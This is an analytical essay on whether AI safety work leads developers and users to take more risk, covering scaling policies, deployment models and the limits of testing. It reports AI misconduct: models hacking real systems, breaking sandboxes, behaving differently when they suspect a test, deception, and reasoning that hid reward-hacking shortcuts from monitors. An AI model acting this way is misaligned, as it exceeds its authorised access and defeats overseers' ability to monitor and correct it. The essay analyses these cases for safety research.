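Accurate evaluations matter even more if danger begins at a threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, a developer has a safety range, the highest capability it can develop or deploy safely, and a capability frontier, the highest it has reached. Deployment is safe as long as the frontier stays below the safety range. The developer could respond to every advance in safety by raising capability to just under the new limit and still take no risk. Doing this requires good estimates of both quantities and the willingness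 to stop in time. A developer that slightly overestimates its safety range could go straight from safe to unsafe deployment.

### Whether developers hold back enough for this to matter

Compensation can be large only if danger is holding a developer back from going much further. In the 2024 discussion of Trammell's post, one commenter objected that AI developers were not holding back because of danger and perhaps never would. If so, safety work simply makes AI safer.

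Trammell largely agreed. He added a note to his post saying that the importance of compensation for AI was not obvious to him, and he guessed that safety concerns were not yet holding AI systems back much. He thought this could well change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits but also large risks. They would then have more to gain from going further and more reason to hold back, so extra safety work could greatly affect what they released.

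The commenter also made an argument that applies even if developers become cautious. The developer most likely to cause a catastrophe is the one that thinks the risk is lowest, because it goes ahead while the others wait. Much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. Trammell replied that if most safety work has this effect, risk compensation is a reason to keep focusing on work that does.

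By late 2026, at least one leading developer was holding back somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Better safety tools could shorten this kind of delay, which is the kind of response Trammell describes.

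But the restraint is still small. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay by the standards of the race, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A company that waits six weeks when caution might call for years is still close to its upper limit, so the delay only partly answers the objection.

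### Safety measures that postpone a failure

A safety measure could also do harm without making anyone less cautious. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn the comparison with a climber's chalk into a general argument in *AI Safety*. It has four premises:

1. AI is certain to cause a failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
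3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, nobody should provide the safety measures, whatever the developer's attitude to risk. AI becomes more powerful over time, so a measure that delays the failure also makes it worse. The three philosophers do not extend the argument to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not obviously make them more dangerous over time.

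As with the climber, whether a safety measure raises total risk depends almost entirely on whether failure is certain. Suppose AI is dangerous for two years, and the first failure ends its use. A failure would kill 10,000 people in the first year or 40,000 in the second. A safety measure cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 10% in each year. Without the measure, expected deaths are 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 40,000 = 15,000. With it, they are 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 40,000 = 4,600. But if AI that survives the first year is certain to fail in the second, expected deaths are 25,000 without the measure and 37,000 with it.

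*AI Safety* uses the name Optimism for the view that people can avoid failure altogether. This view is justified only if safety improves faster than the danger grows, because making disasters rarer only postpones the first one. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that safety will improve that fast. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety requires increasingly fine control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And even if safety and danger grew equally fast, chance would sometimes put danger ahead.

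These are reasons to think failure is likely, but they don't make it certain. Under Gan's formula, failure is certain only if the hazard adds up to infinity over time. A constant hazard of 1% a year would do this, but a hazard that starts at 1% and halves every year never adds up to more than 2%, however long people use AI.

Whether hazard can fall that fast is an empirical question. Gan based one scenario on a forecasting group's judgements, not on measurements. In it, safety research has to halve the hazard of the most advanced model almost six times to bring it under a ceiling of roughly 1% a month, which would take at least 17 months even if a developer used all its computing power for safety. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe in this scenario is 75%. One of Gan's slower schedules reduces this to 8%, even if safety research is considerably less productive than the scenario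 assumes. Amodei is also an optimist in this sense, since he believes the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether powerful AI will destroy humanity. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and his co-authors on a related paper failed to show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Yet *AI Safety* itself allows that a superintelligent AI might be as uninterested in people as people are in ants. That point concerns the end of humanity, a much larger event than 10,000 deaths. But if the larger event is so uncertain, certainty about the smaller one needs a better defence.

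The premise that later failures are worse can also be false, because some measures limit the damage of a failure, as a net under the climber would. *AI Safety* replies that such measures face the same obstacles as prevention and may spread failures out over time. If damage grows with the square of the years elapsed, a failure in year 3 does 9 units of damage, while an equal chance of failure in year 1 or year 5 does 13 on average. The arithmetic is right, but the paper gives little reason to expect that limiting damage would spread failures out. It accepts that handles along the cliff might be a good idea, because the climber could also grab them to slow her fall. Strict limits on an AI agent's permissions are similar, since they prevent some failures and contain others.

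Looking only at the first failure causes another problem, which the paper illustrates with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first attack will then kill fifteen times as many people. The paper argues that AI may be different because an early disaster could frighten people into preventing later ones. That argument is in tension with doubts expressed elsewhere in the paper that people can learn from AI failures fast enough.

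People seem to learn something from much smaller failures. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own, as CBS News reported in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI model "very weird and unprecedented"* (2026). Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. It was far less serious than a failure that kills 10,000 people, which suggests that people can learn without first letting a disaster happen. The incident also lends some support to a weaker version of the argument, because fewer people outside OpenAI would have been alarmed if a monitor had quietly stopped the model. Developers could avoid losing that warning by publishing what their monitors catch.

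The remaining premise, that safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails, does not hold for every measure. One reader of Cappelen and colleagues pointed out on the forum LessWrong that many advocates of AI safety want above all to pause or halt development, which would stop AI from becoming more powerful. Another observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising way to align their systems. If so, AI would become more powerful just as quickly without safety measures, and the measures would affect only when it first fails.

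## How safety results affect AI releases, use and permissions

Written rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind connect releases to safety work. The developer tests what a new model can do. If the model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A better safeguard can therefore lead the developer to release a model earlier or more widely. Whether it does depends on how binding the rules are and what the developer would have done without the safeguard.

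### From a test result to a release

Anthropic's policy used to set something close to a strict condition on training and deployment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and is looser. For each threshold, it lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans to have whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious standard that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

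A model reaches one of the thresholds if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. For such a model, Anthropic plans to use classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, exempt only trusted users, and continually try to break its own filters. The recommended standard is a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm".

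Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and they rely on judgement because the policy sets no numerical limit on risk.

Safeguards are one part of the argument behind this judgement. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from their known faults was low, and that its safeguards would probably contain much of the harm that did arise. A better monitor strengthens the third claim, so Anthropic could reach the same overall verdict on a more capable model even if it was less sure of the first two.

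Version 3.4 measures risk partly per user and partly in total. The standard for weapons is based on how much more dangerous each user becomes, which is a poor guide to total risk when there are many users. If a model raises each user's chance of causing a catastrophe by one in a billion per year, 10 million users would add an expected 0.01 catastrophes a year, and a billion users would add one. The overall assessment in the Risk Report could identify this increase in total risk because it covers all of Anthropic's public models. The threshold for sabotage by AI systems also takes scale into account, because it depends on how heavily people rely on the systems and how much access the systems are given.

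Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis only when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks. If it greatly expands an existing model's users or permissions, it can wait until the next regular report to cover the change.

A case from November 2026 shows the difference between judging one model and judging a whole company. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that the company dated one day apart. In the first, Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. In the second, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner notes that both judgments can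 be true. A developer that assessed only its latest model would not have found that the threshold was met.

Anthropic's rule can become less strict after a rival's release. If the risk from the whole industry is already high, the company may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add little to that risk. It must then explain how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors. If this argument plays a major role, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

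Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. These provisions make safeguards less decisive, because a developer can proceed without a better filter if it can cite competition from rivals.

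Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High capability threshold can be released only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

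Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. It releases the model only after an internal governance body accepts the argument. Google says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Both companies apply their thresholds to one model at a time, and neither sets a limit on the total harm from all users.

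### Would the release have come anyway?

A safeguard is a gate if the developer would not release the model without it. Because a gate makes the new use possible, some of the harm from that use is attributable to it. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the safeguard is an addition and only makes the same use safer.

Whether a developer waits for a safety tool before releasing a model can make a large difference to the effect of faster safety work. Suppose a successor will replace a model in 30 weeks, and the model causes 10 harms a week without a filter and 1 with it. The filter could be ready now or in six weeks. If the developer always waits for the filter, the model causes 30 harms if the filter is ready now and 24 if it is ready later, so faster safety work adds 6 harms. If the developer releases the model now regardless, a later filter leads to 84 harms instead of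 30 because the model runs unfiltered for six weeks, so faster safety work prevents 54.

On these figures, the earlier filter reduces expected harm if there is more than a 10% chance that the developer would not have waited. That threshold would be higher if the choice were between a filter and no filter at all, because a developer that waited forever would cause no harm and the filter would be responsible for all 30.

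Anthropic's pause in November 2026 suggests that its releases depend on how well its safety tools work. Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as adding that this had delayed some launches. If his account is accurate, better classifiers will lead directly to the public release of more capable models.

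Similarly, the company limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei also said the delay in training the company's next model could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

The main evidence for all this is the word of Anthropic's chief executive, who has an interest in presenting the company as careful. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice, for reasons that are not obvious. A model might be late for technical reasons, for instance, or the company might lack the computing power to serve it. The company would then have added the classifiers to a model that was delayed anyway, even though it described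 them as a condition for release.

Anthropic's internal records could show whether the launch depended on the classifiers passing their tests. That would be true if the company had set a launch date and had the computing power ready, then moved the date when the classifiers failed a test. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to launch plans, the evaluators could check by comparing the plans before and after a safety result.

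Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

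OpenAI clearly held back one model because of its test results. It is less clear that good results caused the later release, because OpenAI might have been determined to launch some successor that autumn and used the tests only to choose which one. In that case, the evaluation gave the public a better-behaved model but hardly changed how much people used it. It would help to know whether OpenAI planned to keep waiting if GPT-6.2 Astra also failed, or to find a reason to accept the result and launch on schedule.

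A developer can also rewrite a safety rule while a model is approaching its threshold, as the case of OpenAI's earlier model, Astra, shows. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited two signs of growing risk, which were an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework.

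Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards, and later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

On paper, having the safeguards in place was a condition for going ahead. But when a company can revise its own rule, outsiders need to see whether it improved the safeguards to meet the rule or changed the rule to fit the safeguards. OpenAI showed some sign of becoming stricter. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model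 by rewarding good results. It described full safety cases as a goal.

Anthropic has also revised its thresholds. It changed the threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, then declared it met in November. The July change made the threshold harder to reach in one respect, because Anthropic would no longer consider it crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. A study that compared releases with the rules in force at the time would need to account for these changes.

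The move from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5 is still the clearest case of a company widening a restricted release, because Anthropic had said in advance that the missing filters were the obstacle. Even here, the filters may only have made the wider release happen sooner. Without them, pressure from rivals might have led Anthropic to open the model later with weaker filters, which the 30-week example suggests would have been much worse.

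A better evaluation can also delay a release. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The following month, it said that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. If the new method exposed the classifiers' weaknesses, a safety tool held releases back.

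Monitoring can limit use more directly, by taking up computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. If this means each task needs 20% more computing, the same machines can run only about 83% as many tasks. A developer short of machines would have to run fewer tasks until it got more machines.

Another benefit of a gate is that it gives the developer a commercial reason to build safeguards. Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power because a company can end a pause by making its technology safer. Wider use offsets part of the gain in safety, but the prospect of it may also be why the developer funds the safeguard.

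### How client firms respond to better controls

Companies that buy AI systems also decide how widely to use them and what to let them access. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the economist Sukwoong Choi models a firm that chooses its level of deployment, α, and its spending on security, d. Security spending pays for monitoring and detection, which make a breach less likely. Three other quantities are fixed: the AI's capability, θ; how well prepared the firm is to use it, μ; and how much damage a breach does, λ. Controls that contain a breach, such as limiting access and separating sensitive data, lower λ.

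Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access, so that a breach causes damage of λαθ. The firm's profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

The first two terms are the gain in productivity minus the cost of reorganising work around AI. The third is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage, and the last is security spending. When λθ is greater than 1, the firm does best by setting d = α(√(λθ) − 1). Substituting this into the profit and maximising over α gives

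α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

as long as the result is positive.

A more capable system raises both productivity and possible losses. If θ is smaller than λ, the added losses outweigh the added productivity, and the firm deploys less AI as it improves. With μ = 4 and λ = 4, deployment falls from 2 to 1 as capability rises from 1 to 4, then returns to 2 at a capability of 9 and reaches 5 at 16. Choi calls the initial fall the deployment paradox. Better containment shrinks the range in which it occurs, so controls that limit losses lead firms to use AI more widely.

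Choi's conclusions are about deployment, but the same formula gives the expected loss from breaches. The table shows what happens when containment improves in fourfold steps while capability and preparedness both stay at 4.

| Damage factor (λ) | Deployment (α) | Security spending (d) | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 10 | 12.5 |
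| 0.25 | 7 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 24.5 |
| 0.0625 | 7.75 | 0 | 100% | 1.9 | 30.0 |

The first improvement cuts the damage from a breach of any given deployment by three quarters. In response, the firm deploys five times as much, and its expected loss rises from 4 to 10. Later improvements reduce the loss because deployment is approaching its maximum of 8. The same pattern appeared in Trammell's model when capability had an upper limit.

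Containment also reduces spending on prevention. Once breaches cost the firm little enough, it stops spending on security altogether and accepts that they will happen. Breaches are certain at that point only because Choi's formula assumes that a firm that spends nothing is always breached, but the incentive to cut security spending is real enough. The firm gains at every step because, in this calculation, it bears all the losses itself. If customers bear part of them, the firm will deploy more than is best for everyone overall.

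The model assumes a firm that weighs its losses carefully, and many firms may not. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. Firms that grant broad access before they have controls are not waiting for better ones, so a new control would mostly add protection rather than lead them to grant more access. Choi also presents the link between capability and access as an assumption about firms with weak controls, and the link disappears if a firm gives each system only the access its task requires.

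### Agent developers and their controls

Developers who build agents on top of AI models describe a more direct trade-off. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM for about an hour each. The developers came from different product teams, most often in customer support, information technology and corporate services, and all had worked on reducing the risks of an agent. Each ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order. They also mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls they had used.

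The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product or the business, such as poor performance, failures in live use and loss of users, over more distant effects such as job losses. Lee and colleagues group the reasons for these rankings under two headings, how severe the developers expected the consequences to be and "perceived mitigation readiness", which covers how robust the agent already seemed and how hard the risk would be to reduce. The developers were also more hesitant about safeguards that made the product less valuable or conflicted with its schedule.

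Perceived readiness therefore affected which risks the developers worked on. This is some evidence that beliefs about safeguards influence decisions, but it doesn't show whether a team that trusts its safeguards releases its agent more widely. The team might instead move on to the next risk.

The stronger evidence for risk compensation is that the developers restricted their agents when they lacked good controls, for example by requiring human oversight, limiting the agents' actions or giving them simpler goals. These restrictions took away some of the autonomy that made the agents useful. One developer of an IT agent set a minimum performance of 80% because below this level "the agent is actively harming your system". Developers who accept less useful agents only because they lack better controls would probably relax the restrictions if a reliable monitor became available.

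Interviews at a single point in time can't show whether developers would loosen restrictions on their agents after adopting a monitor. All the interviewees also came from one large company with an ethics board and had dealt with agent risks. Developers at a small start-up may never have imposed the restrictions. A study could test the prediction by recording the permissions of many agents before and after their developers adopted the same monitor, and comparing them with the permissions of agents whose developers adopted it later.

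Developers also have a reason to let agents ask fewer questions. An agent that is unsure what its user wants can stop and ask, but people who are asked too often start approving without reading. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* warns that easy recovery from mistakes makes it tempting to let the agent guess instead.

The danger comes from steps that nobody can reverse. A user who asks an agent to rent a flat may lose the holding deposit even if the system cancels everything else. If developers lower the required confidence for the whole task because most of it is easy to undo, the agent will also make more mistakes with the deposit. The paper proposes recording every reversal against the agent that caused it, as aviation records near misses, so that a mistake stays on the agent's record after it is undone. It also recommends requiring more confidence for actions that are harder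 to reverse. Together, these measures would keep recovery easy without encouraging developers to let agents act on guesses.

### How much users let agents do alone

Coding agents offer some of the best data on permissions, because users can either approve each action or let the agent continue by itself. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

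Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. Many seem to have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be just as safe for mistakes that develop slowly, but it can't stop a single command that deletes important files before anyone reacts.

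These figures show that permissions widen with experience, but not whether safety tools contribute. People may learn which tasks the agent handles well, in which case their trust is justified. They may also grow complacent after many sessions without an accident. People who dislike the agent's mistakes probably stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Following the same people over time would remove the last explanation.

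Other changes tie permissions to safeguards more closely. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84% in the company's internal use. In March 2026, Anthropic added an automatic mode, in which classifiers make many of the decisions that users used to make. *Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company added it because users were approving 93% of requests anyway.

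Here the safety tool leads to wider permissions by design, because it is partly meant to reduce interruptions. This is literally risk compensation, but it need not cancel the benefit. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions, and a tired user who reviews every request stops 400 of them, leaving 600. A sandbox that stops 900 leaves only 100, even if the user no longer reviews anything. If the user kept reviewing and still caught 40% of what got through the sandbox, 60 would remain. Giving up review therefore lets 40 more harmful actions through, which shrinks the reduction from 540 to 500. The user would have to run the agent six times as much to return to the original 600.

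People can leave an agent running if it rarely asks for approval. A user who has to approve every command can supervise one or two agents, but with a good sandbox the same user might run ten, because the sandbox saves time on approvals. The relevant measure is therefore the number of harmful actions per user, which reflects both the safeguard and the extra work the user hands over. A figure per session or per action would omit that extra work and make the tool look safer than it is.

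### Growth in use

Use of AI has grown quickly over the same period. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly active users (*ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*). By September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That is growth of up to a half in about a year. Other things being equal, harm per user had to fall by up to a third to keep total harm level.

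That calculation assumes that each person uses the system as much as before and for similar purposes. If the average user also gave it twice as many tasks, total use would have tripled, and harm per task would have had to fall by two thirds to keep total harm from rising. Agents make such growth in use more likely, because one instruction can now set off many actions. Growth in harmless conversation matters much less than growth in tasks that involve payments, private data or control of other software, so the number of users is only a rough guide to risk.

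Lower prices and more capable models also bring in users, so the growth doesn't show that safety tools caused it. Some safeguards probably discourage use, since a filter that refuses harmless questions makes a product worse. The effect of a safeguard on use would be easier to see if developers introduced it for some customers before others. Anthropic's refined biology filter of August 2026 allows a rough version of this comparison. If biology questions rose sharply after the change while questions on other subjects continued on their earlier trend, the filter would be the most likely cause.

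## Failures the tools miss, and failures that strike together

A developer that widens access after good safety results depends on those results being right. If a tool removes 90% of the harm and the developer believes it removes 99%, the developer will think use can safely grow a hundredfold when the real limit is tenfold. This kind of mistake made extra safety work so dangerous in Trammell's model. The two main reasons to expect such mistakes are that tests are poor at finding rare failures and that ordinary use may give no sign of a failure that strikes many deployments at once before it happens.

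### What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose a developer runs an agent through 3,000 test tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks, a failure rate at that limit would produce about 10,000 failures.

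In general, n clean tests give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Ruling out a rate above one in 10 million would take 30 million clean tests. The same test result becomes less reassuring as use grows. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on expected failures is about 10 for 10,000 tasks, but 10,000 for 10 million tasks. A developer that expands use without further testing therefore knows less about total harm than before.

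The same reasoning applies to hours of attack. Anthropic's outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. If such discoveries come at a steady rate, that rate could still be as high as about one per 330 hours, and users who spent 100,000 hours trying could find up to 300. This estimate is too high if the testers were more skilled than the average attacker, but 1,000 hours of testing still can't establish much about a product open to everyone.

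These bounds also hold only for the kind of case the developer sampled. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed the missing set only while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. A larger first search would not have found the fourth incident if it had still left out the transcripts containing it.

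A test can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of further evidence that Anthropic shared.

Even a good measurement should reassure people only if they decided beforehand what result would worry them. In Anthropic's biology tests, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Anthropic judged that the new result did not reach its next threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that nobody had said what higher number would have. He doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump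 in advance. Without a fixed limit, a developer can accept a long series of results that are each slightly worse than the last.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic tests whether its models respect the limits of a sandbox by weakening the sandbox and recording whether they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is an apparent twelvefold improvement in five months, but the newer model also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

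Suppose, as an invented example, that a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of scenarios and never crosses the boundary in those, but crosses it in 31% of the rest. The measured rate is then 3.1%. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate is 31%, only slightly below the old 39%. The developer would think use could grow more than twelvefold before total harm returned to its old level, but the true factor is about 1.3. If suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, the same measured rate of 3.1% is also the real rate, and the improvement is genuine.

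There is some evidence that models act differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to review transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The shares for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did.

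A model's awareness of testing makes its test score less informative, but doesn't show that the score is too optimistic. The model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that behaves worse when it believes it is in a simulation could be safer in real use than its test score suggests.

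Evaluators could compare how often the model crosses the boundary when it shows suspicion that it is being tested and when it shows none. This would be only a partial check, because scenarios that look artificial may also differ in other ways, and the model may be suspicious without showing it. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

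### Google's training accident

Google measured a case in which the signs of a problem became rarer while the problem grew. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while solution features associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

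Anyone monitoring only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by about a quarter. A developer that based its release plans on that conclusion would expand use of a model that had probably become worse.

The case is limited, since the run was small and not part of any production model. Most shortcuts still came with some mention at the end, so a monitor that read the reasoning would still have been of some use. There is good reason to blame the penalty, because talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google could see the gap because it also examined the solutions, and the general lesson for developers is to check a monitor against something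 other than its own alarms.

### The false sense of security, and tests that raise the alarm

Guest and colleagues discuss several ways in which safety work could make people too confident. The simplest is that people misjudge a single system. They cite a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so human evaluators thought it was grasping the object. A safeguard may also prevent one danger but not a similar one. For instance, a language model that refuses to discuss using viruses as weapons might still give advice about other pathogens.

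People may also generalise too far from a success. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use available techniques to improve its Bing chatbot, which misbehaved in public in 2023. A well-behaved chatbot might have persuaded people that the whole problem was under control, even though the techniques would not necessarily have worked on more capable systems. The public misbehaviour did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. But as with the Hugging Face hack, a developer could preserve the warning by publishing what it had fixed and adding that the fix might not last.

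Their remaining worry is "safety-washing," work that a company does mainly to appear safe. Such work can lead everyone, except perhaps the company itself, to perceive less risk. That would not make the company more reckless, but it could make customers and regulators less careful.

Client firms may be particularly easy to reassure. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Customers may not know about those failures, and commercial secrecy keeps the two sides from sharing what they know. A bank that reads an excellent test report may not be able to tell whether the tests resemble its own work.

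But evaluations can also raise perceived risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its normal practice, and the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's public models were off. The test caused some of the harm it uncovered, but it hardly gave anyone a false sense of security.

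Anthropic did become more cautious that summer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. The company also found that the new model was better at hacking, so it gave Fable 5.1's filters a wider safety margin, even though they would block some harmless requests. Anthropic still released the model with these stricter filters, whereas OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra had stopped a release altogether.

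Ten weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, whose filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Pogorelec reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If they are, customers gained a more useful product that is no less safe, but if the robustness tests missed something, Anthropic loosened its filters based on flawed evidence. The change shows how quickly a developer can relax extra caution once it believes its tools have improved.

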